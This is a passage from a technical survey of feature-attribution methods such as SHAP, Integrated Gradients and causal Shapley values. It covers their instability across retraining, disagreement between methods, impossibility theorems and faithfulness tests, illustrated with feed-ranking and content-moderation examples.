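Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different random seeds, and measured a feature's importance by the average size of its SHAP values. They called a dataset unstable if it had at least one pair of features, with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, that more than 10 per cent of the models ranked in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The proportion was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

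The researchers call 68 per cent a conservative figure because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. A pair with a true rate of 10 per cent has only a 32 per cent chance of being counted. But using so few models can also cause false alarms. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5 per cent still has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs that varied independently, at least one would cross it about 90 per cent of the time. False alarms may therefore explain part of the high figure for datasets with many features.

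A dataset counts towards the 68 per cent even if its only unstable pair is two features near the bottom of the ranking, where a swap hardly matters. The survey is good evidence that retraining often changes some part of a feature ranking, but it does not show that the most important feature changes that often. The datasets are also general machine-learning benchmarks, not data from feeds or moderation systems.

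Retraining can change an attribution more or less than sampling noise does. Using the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples, then explained 20 separately trained networks. Sampling noise made 11 per cent of feature pairs unstable with 50 background records and 4 per cent with 200. Among the separately trained networks, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable. The comparison probably overstates the effect of retraining, because each network also had different test data. When the researchers held the test data fixed for boosted trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 per cent.

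Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more than the background sample on small datasets, but less on their two larger ones. The tumour dataset has only 569 records, which leaves a lot of room for models to differ. Caraker and colleagues also averaged importance over many records, which cancels some of the noise in individual explanations. The result from the tumour data may not apply to a platform with billions of training examples.

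### Why boosted trees favour the first split

Boosted trees are common in ranking, and LambdaMART, the method behind some of the search rankers discussed earlier, uses them. The software trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the previous ones. Suppose that likes and views are almost equally useful, and the first tree happens to split on likes. That split removes part of the signal that the two features share. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), an earlier paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, the remaining errors then slightly favour likes again. Over many trees, this small advantage can add up to a large difference in importance, even though the initial choice was close to arbitrary.

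*The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula for the size of this difference. If likes and views have correlation ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variation in views is new information once the model has used likes. The formula therefore predicts that the first feature will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the second, or 5.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations that counted how often trees split on each feature, the first feature did get more importance, but the ratio was only about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three.

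Adding more trees to the same model makes the problem worse. The earlier paper tested this on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, using a stability score where 1 means repeated runs give the same ranking. An ordinary boosted-tree model scored 0.958, and a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. Random forests train their trees independently, so any imbalance between equally useful features should shrink as the number of trees grows.

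Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem either. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, produces the same model every time if it uses all the rows and columns of the same data for every tree. But when the researchers kept the seed fixed and trained on different random selections of 80 per cent of the tumour data, 45 of the 435 feature pairs were still unstable. A platform that retrains on new posts changes its training data in much the same way.

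### Averaging over many models

If chance partly determines whether a trained model relies on likes or views, averaging the attributions from many training runs should cancel out its effect. For the two rankers above, the average is 0.5 for likes and 0.5 for views. DASH, a version of this method by Caraker and colleagues, trains models with varied settings, keeps the accurate ones, selects a group that use different features, and averages their SHAP values. The models must be trained independently, so a single model with thousands of trees does not have the same effect.

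On the artificial data, DASH and a simpler average over models trained with different seeds both scored about 0.98 for stability. They differed more on the tumour data, where Caraker and colleagues report 0.925 for DASH, 0.862 for the simpler average and 0.376 for the usual single model.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. To keep the chance of putting two features in the wrong order at about 5 per cent, the number of models must be at least

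2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, but for "worst perimeter" and "worst area" the formula gives about 120. With averages of 25 models, the order of these two still flipped 30 per cent of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was probably only one possible average.

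Averaging makes the ranking stable, but it can produce ties. If likes and views are interchangeable, their average attributions converge, so they should be reported as equally important. The ranking is then no longer "complete" in the theorem's sense. Since the order of likes and views was arbitrary anyway, little is lost for someone who wants to know which kinds of information help predict engagement, but an engineer who wants to know what the current ranker does with views loses information they need.

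### Explaining one decision by one model

The theorem concerns rankings of features across a dataset and across retrained models, so it does not prevent SHAP from being faithful to one decision by one deployed model. If the first ranker scored the post, then 0.8 for likes and 0.2 for views is a correct interventional attribution, whatever another training run might have produced. The averaged attribution, 0.5 for each feature, would be wrong for that decision, and an average over 25 models would include 24 that did not score the post.

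A platform that wants to explain an old decision needs to keep the model that made it, along with the background data and software settings. An attribution from a retrained model may give a different reason for the same outcome. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 boosted-tree models and five correlated income features. For 43.2 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model the lender used.

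They found similar instability in text. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on posts from online discussion groups, using word frequencies as features. The top-ranked word was unstable for 60 per cent of the posts, and the top three words for 91 per cent. But when they ranked words by importance across the whole collection, only two pairs of words were unstable. Individual explanations can therefore change a lot even when the overall ranking is stable.

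Evidence for language models is weaker. The researchers trained DistilBERT five times on sentences from film reviews and found that 14.5 per cent of neighbouring word pairs changed order. They used attention weights instead of SHAP, and with only five models, a single dissenting model was enough to make a pair count as unstable.

Caraker and colleagues argue that individual attributions are, on average, at least as unstable as overall importance, because averaging over many cases removes some of the variation. Individual posts can be exceptions. For example, if neither the post nor the baseline has any reports, interventional SHAP gives reports an attribution of zero in every retrained model. An attribution is more likely to change when a post differs from the baseline in several correlated features, such as having unusually many likes and views.

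### Switching to another method

Even with a fixed model and no sampling noise, two methods can give different answers, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients did for the removed post. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. They either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

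The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a neural network that classified news articles, the researchers compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of these words had the same position in both lists. This is a strict measure, because moving the last word on a list to the top changes every position. The correlation between the full rankings does not have this problem, but it was also low. On average, it was 0.113 between KernelSHAP and the other methods, and 0.273 between LIME and the others.

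The size of the features also mattered. When LIME and KernelSHAP explained images divided into large regions, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method that ranked individual pixels was 0.001. Grouping the words of a post into phrases might therefore reduce disagreement, though the study did not test this for text.

Dhara and Sheth (2026) studied toxic comments, and Pandey and colleagues (2026) benchmarked recommenders. Both groups also found differences between methods, but neither repeated these measurements.

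More computation cannot settle such disagreements, which Sarpong and Commey trace to choices built into each method, such as the baseline, the path and the treatment of absent features. In practice, people often choose between methods by reputation. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists conflicting explanations, the participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, rather than the explanation itself.

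Agreement between methods does not prove that an explanation is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations, which lets a developer control how much the methods agree. A model's owner can also make its attributions look harmless while barely changing its predictions.

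## Does a large attribution mean that the feature caused the decision?

Suppose a platform kept the model that scored the removed post, chose a sensible baseline and computed exact SHAP values, and the number of reports got the largest attribution. This still doesn't show that the model would have given the post a lower score with slightly fewer reports. It also doesn't show that the post would have stayed up if it had annoyed fewer people, because that depends on things outside the model, such as why people reported it.

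### One attribution, two opposite slopes

Consider a moderation model whose only input is the report rate. The baseline has no reports and scores 0.1. The post has a report rate of 0.5 and scores 0.8. Completeness requires reports to get an attribution of 0.7, because no other feature can share the credit. Here are two models that fit this description:

| Report rate | Score, steady model | Score, peaked model |
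|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 (the post) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.7 |

A platform might want the peaked model because an unusually high report rate can indicate an organised campaign. Under that model, slightly fewer reports would have raised the post's score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients correctly attribute 0.7 to reports in both cases, because they compare the post with one that nobody reported. They don't show what happens between 0.4 and 0.6.

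### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Imagine someone who sees only the attributions and has to say whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. They can use any rule they like, such as answering "yes" whenever the attribution is positive, and the rule may involve chance. The theorem evaluates the rule by two numbers:

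- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" among all the models whose output would rise.
- Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct "no" among all the models whose output would not rise.

For any complete and linear attribution method and any sufficiently rich class of models, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. A coin toss that ignores the attributions gives one half for each, which also adds up to 1.

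The two models in the table have identical attributions, so any rule based on attributions must return "yes" with the same probability p for both. That answer is correct with probability p for the steady model and 1 − p for the peaked one. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1.

Roughly stated, the theorem, first posted in 2022, requires two conditions. The class must contain models that behave differently near the input but the same at the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition because the functions they compute can bend almost anywhere. The baseline must also lie outside the small region that the question is about. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP, but not conditional SHAP. It also applies to related questions, such as whether the output depends on a feature at all near the input.

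The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere. If an item's like count is above average and gets a positive interventional attribution from a linear ranker, then more likes must raise the score. The same inference is safe for any model whose score is known to always rise with likes, though the direction is then already known without the attribution.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. For any rule, some pair of models will make it fail, but the models that platforms train may not be like that pair. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained models, and attributions often did little better than guessing at how those models would behave. The experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice too, though they don't show how often attributions for a particular feed ranker would mislead someone.

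They propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. For the two models above, one extra run of each is enough. With the report rate at 0.6, the steady model outputs 0.94 and the peaked one outputs 0.7. An engineer who can run the model has little reason to infer these outputs from an attribution.

### How much does an explanation rule out?

Even if an attribution can't reveal the slope, it might reveal something else about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies this more general question by comparing the set of models that give the post its observed score with the smaller set that also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random samples of other posts, the smaller set can't reproduce every pattern of scores that the larger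 set can.

By this definition, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A post's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the post. A deep enough tree can put each of the other posts in a sample in its own tiny leaf, containing none of those inputs, and give it any score. The SHAP values stay the same, so they can't be used to infer how the model scored the sample.

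The result holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Someone who knows exactly how much 4,213 likes added to a score still can't tell how much 4,214 would have added unless they also know that the function changes slowly.

SHAP becomes informative when the trees have limited depth. The proof requires a sample with more posts than the tree has leaves, so that the tree can't give each post an arbitrary score. This is realistic for a tree of depth 10, which has at most 1,024 leaves. But matching an ensemble of 1,000 such trees could take a single tree of depth 10,000, which could have more leaves than any sample has posts. The result therefore gives little reason to trust SHAP on large boosted-tree rankers.

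Günther and colleagues suggest publishing explanations together with information about the model's stability. For example, if a platform guaranteed that one extra like never changes a score by more than 0.001, an attribution would also give information about similar posts. They add that naming an arbitrary counterfactual, meaning an input that gets a different decision, is uninformative for complex models, but naming the closest one is informative because every closer input must get the same decision as the original.

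### What would have kept the removed post up?

The removed post in the running example scores 0.9, above the threshold of 0.7. With toxicity at 1, as before, the post would have stayed up at any report rate below 0.5. With the report rate at 1 and toxicity at t, the score is 0.3 + 0.3t + 0.3t², which is below 0.7 when t is below about 0.76.

Without the formula, the author might try to work this out from the attributions. The score had to fall by a little over 0.2. SHAP gave reports 0.25, so it would be natural to think that about four fifths of the reports had to go. This is how such estimates compare with the true answers, starting from the baseline t = r = 0:

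| | Toxicity | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP attribution | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients attribution | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Limit estimated from SHAP | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| Limit estimated from Integrated Gradients | 0.6 | 0 |
| True limit | 0.76 | 0.5 |

Both methods correctly show that toxicity needs the smaller change, but the interaction term makes the necessary changes look much larger than they are. SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction, but lowering either feature reduces the whole interaction. Setting reports to zero would lower the score by 0.4, not 0.25.

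With other settings, even the order of the attributions can be misleading. With the baseline t = 1, r = 0, toxicity gets an attribution of zero, yet lowering it by a quarter would still have saved the post. If the threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.7, reports would still get an attribution of 0.25 under the original baseline, but even removing all reports would not save the post, because a post with t = 1 and no reports scores 0.5.

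The smallest change may also involve both features. Lowering each to 0.82 reduces the score to about 0.69, although neither change would be enough alone. Neither a list of separate limits nor a list of attributions would show this.

### Changing the post instead of the input

These counterfactuals describe what happens when someone edits a number in the model's input. A post's author can't edit those numbers directly but can change the wording, which may change the toxicity estimate, the number of people who report the post and how many people see it. Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave such relations out of their argument for interventional SHAP, which concerns only the inputs' effects inside the algorithm.

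Suppose that half of the report rate responds to toxicity and the other half would have occurred anyway, so that r = 0.5 + 0.5t. If the author had written a milder post from the start, the score would have been

0.25 + 0.35t + 0.15t² + 0.15t³

and the post would have stayed up with t below about 0.80, instead of 0.76. Milder wording would also have reduced the reports, so a smaller change would have been enough. But if the author edits the post after the reports have arrived, r is still 1 and the limit is still 0.76. The same is true if a group was going to report the post whatever it contained. The model, the post and the attributions are the same in all three situations, and the useful advice differs.

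A feature can even have a large attribution when changing it in the world would have no effect. Suppose the number of likes equals a post's appeal plus the size of the author's audience, and appeal and audience size are unrelated. A ranker that wants to measure appeal can use

score = likes − audience size

For a post one unit above average in both likes and audience size, SHAP gives likes +1 and audience size −1. An extra unit of audience also brings an extra unit of likes, so having more followers doesn't change the score, although the post's author might conclude from the −1 that it hurts the post.

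Statisticians call a variable like audience size a suppressor. It has no statistical association with the outcome the model predicts, but it helps the model remove noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP (both interventional and conditional) and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors. This is a fault if the attribution is supposed to identify features related to the outcome, but it seems correct as a description of the ranker, because the ranker does subtract audience size.

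### Likes that came from an earlier ranking

Rankers add another complication because their past decisions produce some of their inputs. For example, suppose 5 per cent of viewers like each of two posts, P and Q. By chance, the feed shows P first, and P gets 1,000 views and 50 likes while Q gets 100 views and 5 likes. When the ranker next runs, it uses the number of likes and puts P first again.

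Attributing the difference between their scores assigns all of it to likes. This correctly describes the ranker, but it doesn't mean that readers prefer P. The 45 extra likes came from P's earlier position. The attribution can't show this because the calculation starts with the like counts and includes no information about how they arose.

The same thing can happen to a demoted post. Suppose a platform demotes a post by mistake for one day. Few people see it, so it gets few likes, and the next day the ranker gives it a low score. An attribution for that score would show low engagement as the main reason. The platform could truthfully report this to the author, who would conclude that readers weren't interested, when most of them never saw the post.

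Using likes per view would give P and Q the same value, 5 per cent, but wouldn't remove the problem entirely. People near the top of a feed may be more willing to like things than people who have scrolled for ten minutes, and the earlier ranking also affected which readers saw the post. Past rankings affect training too, because a platform can learn how people respond only to posts that it showed them.

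### Adding a causal graph to SHAP

Several researchers have tried to make SHAP account for relations like these. Their methods start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, such as from views to likes, but differ in how they use the arrows.

Ordinary SHAP averages over every order in which features can be added. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for everything one can predict from it, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. This gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. An engineer who knows only one causal relation can still use the method, which enforces that relation and averages over the remaining orders. The method uses conditional expectations to fill in absent features.

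Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here "do" means setting the present features to their values in the real world and letting the effects follow. Setting views to a high value raises the expected number of likes if views cause likes, but leaves likes unchanged if likes cause views. Interventional SHAP sets values only in the model's input, where setting one feature has no effect on the others.

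Both methods can be tried on the ranker from earlier that uses only likes, with a correlation of 0.9 between likes and views and a post where both equal 1. Heskes and colleagues derived the general formulas for such a model under four causal graphs. With these numbers, they give the following credits, with views first and likes second:

| How views and likes are related | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
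|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views cause likes | 0 / 1 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| Likes cause views | 0 / 1 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Something else causes both | 0 / 1 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0 / 1 |
| Each causes the other | 0 / 1 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.55 |

The ranker, the post and the data are the same in every row. Interventional and conditional SHAP don't use the graph, so their columns don't change. The asymmetric method can't distinguish a shared cause from mutual influence, because neither determines which feature comes first. Heskes and colleagues consider this a flaw. If a popular topic brings both views and likes, buying extra views wouldn't bring any likes, so views should get an attribution of zero.

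Causal Shapley values can also divide a feature's credit into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value is replaced and the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change that comes from the shift in that distribution. In the first row, the 0.45 for views is all indirect, because the ranker doesn't use views. Interventional SHAP includes only direct effects, so it assigns zero credit to a cause that works entirely through other features.

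Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and does not use the season. Interventional SHAP gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter. But people asked to explain the number of rentals would probably mention that 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

It isn't obvious whether views should get 0.9 or 0.45 in the first row. The asymmetric method gives 0.9 because it credits the root cause with everything that follows from it. The causal method gives 0.45 because it averages over two cases, one where someone sets views before likes and one where likes come first. Heskes and colleagues say the preference may depend on the context, and cite psychological theories on both sides. They also combine the two methods into an asymmetric causal version, which gives 0.9 and 0.1 in the first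 row.

Restricting the orders can move credit from one feature to another even when neither influences the other. They show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. If the features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, each gets 0.25 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second doesn't change the data, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

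Ordering features by time can mislead in a similar way. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. With the steps in order, the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. But the recordings were arbitrary snapshots, so no part was systematically more informative than another. The early steps got the credit because they came first and the later ones repeated their information. If a platform applied this ordering to a user's history, the oldest likes could get most of the credit just because they came first.

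### Proxies for a trait

A proxy is a feature that carries information about something else, such as a dialect word that indicates where an author comes from. A model can use proxies in place of a trait that isn't among its inputs, or alongside the trait itself.

Frye, Rowat and Feige examined the second case with a neural network that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. The researchers explain this by the connection between sex and marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the network also used.

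The calculation also works for a trait that isn't one of the model's inputs, as long as researchers know the trait for a sample of people. For example, suppose the first row of the table showed an author's dialect instead of views, and the words in the post instead of likes. The dialect affects the words and the classifier uses the words, so dialect gets 0.9. The identity-term swaps in the audit of moderation services wouldn't detect this, because they change which group a post mentions, not how members of that group write.

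Not every influence of a trait is unfair, so Frye, Rowat and Feige also ran a test with the order reversed. They created two artificial sets of university admissions data. In one, men did better only because women more often applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men were also more likely to have an unrecorded referral. The gap in admissions was similar, at 62 against 38 per cent in the first set and 64 against 36 in the second. They put department before gender, so gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Its value was close to zero for the first set and clearly above zero for the second.

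The classifier had no record of referrals in the second set, so it presumably learned to use gender as a proxy for them. The test detected this, but only because the researchers had decided that choice of department was a fair route for gender to affect admission. A moderation team would face the same kind of decision. If speakers of a dialect use a particular slur more often among friends, the team has to decide whether the slur is a legitimate reason for a higher score, because a graph can't determine that.

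In moderation, a feature can also be an effect of the outcome the model predicts, rather than a cause. For example, people report a post because it breaks the rules. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that asymmetric Shapley values behave inconsistently in such cases. When one feature acts through another, its credit depends on whether the features cause the predicted outcome or result from it.

### Credit for arrows

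A single number for toxicity doesn't show how much of its influence went through reports. Shapley Flow, another method from 2020, assigns credit to the arrows in the graph instead of the features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) explains that Shapley Flow calculates a value for each path through the graph, then credits each arrow with the sum of the values of the paths that use it.

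Take a simpler moderation score, 0.5 × toxicity + 0.3 × reports, with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero. Suppose toxicity causes two thirds of the reports and an organised campaign causes the rest. The arrows then get:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Toxicity → score | 0.5 |
| Toxicity → reports | 0.2 |
| Campaign → reports | 0.1 |
| Reports → score | 0.3 |

Any line that separates the original causes from the score crosses arrows worth 0.8 in total. A cut just before the score gives 0.5 for toxicity and 0.3 for reports, which is the interventional SHAP answer. A cut just after the original causes gives 0.7 for toxicity and 0.1 for the campaign. The two answers don't conflict, since they describe the same influence at different stages. This format seems the most useful of the three for a moderator who wants to know whether a campaign mattered, but it needs the most information, because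 someone has to know that the campaign existed and how many reports it produced.

### Where does the graph come from?

Platforms rarely have a complete causal graph. Users of the software package *shapr* (2025) must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, they must also state which groups of features have hidden common causes. Frye, Rowat and Feige recommend having an expert verify the causal relations, because incorrect ones would cancel the benefits of their method.

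Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to estimate the graph from data. Their method works as follows:

1. An algorithm called PC starts with every pair of variables connected. It removes a connection if the two variables are independent once it accounts for others, and then determines the direction of as many arrows as it can.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along a path and adding up the paths gives each feature's total effect on the outcome.
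3. The software computes Shapley values, filling in absent features according to the graph.
4. It multiplies each feature's value by that feature's share of the total effects, then rescales all the values so that they add up to the model's output minus its average.

The researchers tested this on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, but coffee itself has no effect on the risk. For a model trained on these data, KernelSHAP gave coffee an attribution of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35, close to the 5.22 the researchers got when they ran SHAP without coffee.

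Causal SHAP gives coffee a value of zero because the graph has no path from coffee to cancer, and it would do so however the model used coffee. The zero is correct about what causes cancer, but it probably misrepresents the model. KernelSHAP is interventional, so its value for coffee, as large as 1.95, suggests that the model did use it.

This could be seriously misleading in moderation. Suppose the graph correctly shows that toxic wording leads to both rule-breaking and reports, with no arrow from reports to rule-breaking. For the removed post, Causal SHAP would then give toxicity the full 0.7 and reports nothing, even though the post would have stayed up if its report rate had been below 0.5. An author targeted by a reporting campaign would be wrongly told that reports played no part.

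The last step, rescaling, can break SHAP's consistency property, although Ng and colleagues write that the rescaled values keep it. Suppose two independent features contribute 1 and 2 to a score and have causal shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Weighting the contributions by these shares gives 0.8 and 0.4, and rescaling to a total of 3 gives 2 and 1. If the model changes so that the second feature contributes only 1, the rescaled values are 1.6 and 0.4. The first feature's attribution has fallen from 2 to 1.6, although the model uses it as before.

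On real medical data, Causal SHAP's gains over KernelSHAP were small. The researchers added features in order of importance and measured how well a model could tell patients with a disease from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.859 and KernelSHAP 0.855, with standard deviations of more than 0.02 over five runs. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.627 and 0.626. Asymmetric Shapley values and Shapley Flow did worse than KernelSHAP on both datasets, even though they used a causal graph. The test measures how useful the features are for predicting the disease, not whether they cause it.

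Estimating the graph doesn't remove the need for assumptions. The PC algorithm, as used here, assumes that no hidden variable affects the data. On a social network, hidden variables include reporting campaigns, news events and the feed's earlier rankings. Even without them, data can be compatible with several graphs. Given only likes and views, PC would find that the two are connected but could not determine which causes the other, and the table above shows how much depends on the direction. Rozenfeld argues that any method using only a model and its data has some version of this problem, because neither contains the causal information. He still prefers explicit causal assumptions to hidden ones, which seems right, because readers can at least dispute assumptions they can see.

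### Changing the live system at random

A platform can run randomized experiments, which outside researchers usually can't. To find out whether readers prefer P or Q, it could toss a coin for each reader to decide which post appears first. Each post would then appear first about equally often, to similar groups of readers. If both got about the same number of likes, P's original lead came from its position. The platform wouldn't need a causal graph, because the coin toss is unrelated to every other influence on likes, including those nobody has thought of.

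The same approach can test how the system uses a feature. The platform could ignore reports when scoring a random half of its posts, then compare how many posts it removes from each half. The result would include consequences that no attribution covers. For example, posts that stay up longer might collect more reports, and moderators might remove some of them later anyway.

Such an experiment measures an average effect, but reports might make no difference to most posts and determine the outcome for a few. Posts in the same feed also compete for space, so boosting half of them pushes the other half down, and comparing the halves would exaggerate the benefit of the boost. Randomly assigning whole groups of readers to different rankers reduces this problem but needs many more people. Some experiments would also be hard to justify, such as leaving up likely threats to see how they affect the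 people targeted.

No experiment can show what would have happened to a particular post if its author had worded it differently last week. But if the platform kept the model and the inputs, it can answer questions about the model's part in the decision without an experiment or an attribution. For example, it can run the removed post again with a report rate of 0.4, and the score will be 0.66.

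## How can an attribution be checked?

Another way to test an attribution is to run the model again. If the attribution shows a word as the main reason for a high score, deleting that word should lower the score. Many faithfulness tests are based on this idea. Others change the model instead of the input, or use a model whose behaviour is already known.

### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that researchers still use widely for text. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m the model's probability for the class it predicted:

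comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that the highlighted words alone produce nearly the same confidence as the full text.

Suppose a classifier scores "You stupid idiot" at 0.90. Removing either insult lowers the score to 0.85, and removing both lowers it to 0.10. The same classifier scores "Kill them" at 0.90 but each word alone at 0.10.

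| Text | Highlighted | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You stupid idiot | idiot | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| You stupid idiot | stupid, idiot | 0.80 | 0 |
| Kill them | kill | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Highlighting "idiot" passes the second test but fails the first, because "stupid" alone keeps the score high. Highlighting "kill" does the reverse, because the score is high only when both words are present. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that a highlight can mean either that the score depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. Whoever picks the test has to decide which meaning applies.

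SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce scores rather than highlights, so the tester also needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and compare them with those for a random ordering. This comparison is essential for interpreting the results. On a task that checks claims against source texts, attention weights scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness, only slightly above the 0.034 for a random ordering, while LIME scored 0.212.

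Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) give an example from *ferret*, a software library for these tests, in which a real model rated "Great movie for a great nap!" as positive with a probability of 0.92. SHAP gave most of the credit to the two uses of "great", and scored 0.41 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency. Integrated Gradients gave every word a negative attribution. The library ignores words with negative attributions, so it had nothing to delete, and the method scored 0.00 for comprehensiveness and 1.00 for sufficiency. The 1.00 can't be a measured fall in probability, since the probability was only 0.92 at the start.

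A third test in the library deletes each word separately and checks whether the falls in the model's output come in the same order as the attributions. Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP on this test, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.43. SHAP may have an advantage in deletion tests generally, because it also computes its attributions by removing words.

### Predicting the size of a change

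Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the attributions only to choose words. Attributions of 0.45 and 0.25 would pass or fail exactly as 0.69 and 0.01 would. A measure called infidelity tests the numbers themselves:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here I is a change subtracted from the input, φ · I is the fall that the attributions predict, and the square bracket is the actual fall. Lower values are better. For the removed post with baseline t = r = 0, each feature differs from the baseline by exactly 1, so an attribution also predicts the fall per unit of change:

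| Change | Actual fall | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reports to 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Toxicity to 0.9 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Reports to 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Infidelity averaged over the first three rows is 0.015 for SHAP, 0.017 for Integrated Gradients and 0.15 for the gradient. In the last two rows, the gradient predicts both falls almost perfectly, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients underestimate them by about half. A good result therefore shows only that the attributions predict the model's response to the kind of change the tester chose.

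### What should replace a deleted part?

Every deletion test needs a replacement for the deleted part, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with one image classifier. They replaced the most important pixels with values such as zeros, averages, noise or shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement.

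They also proved that this happens with linear models. If the test sets deleted features to zero, Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods. If it adds random noise instead, the plain gradient is among the best. The feed ranker from earlier, 5 × freshness + 2 × affinity, shows why. For a post with freshness 0.1 and affinity 0.9, setting freshness to zero lowers the score by 0.5, and setting affinity to zero lowers it by 1.8. But the same amount of noise moves the score 2.5 times as far when added to freshness as when added to affinity, whatever the post's values are.

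An insertion test does the opposite, starting with only filler and restoring the most important parts first. Its ranking of methods was much more stable. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the classifier had learned from. The test mostly rewarded methods for quickly turning a strange image into a normal one. The classifier also confidently recognised objects in most of the images made entirely of filler.

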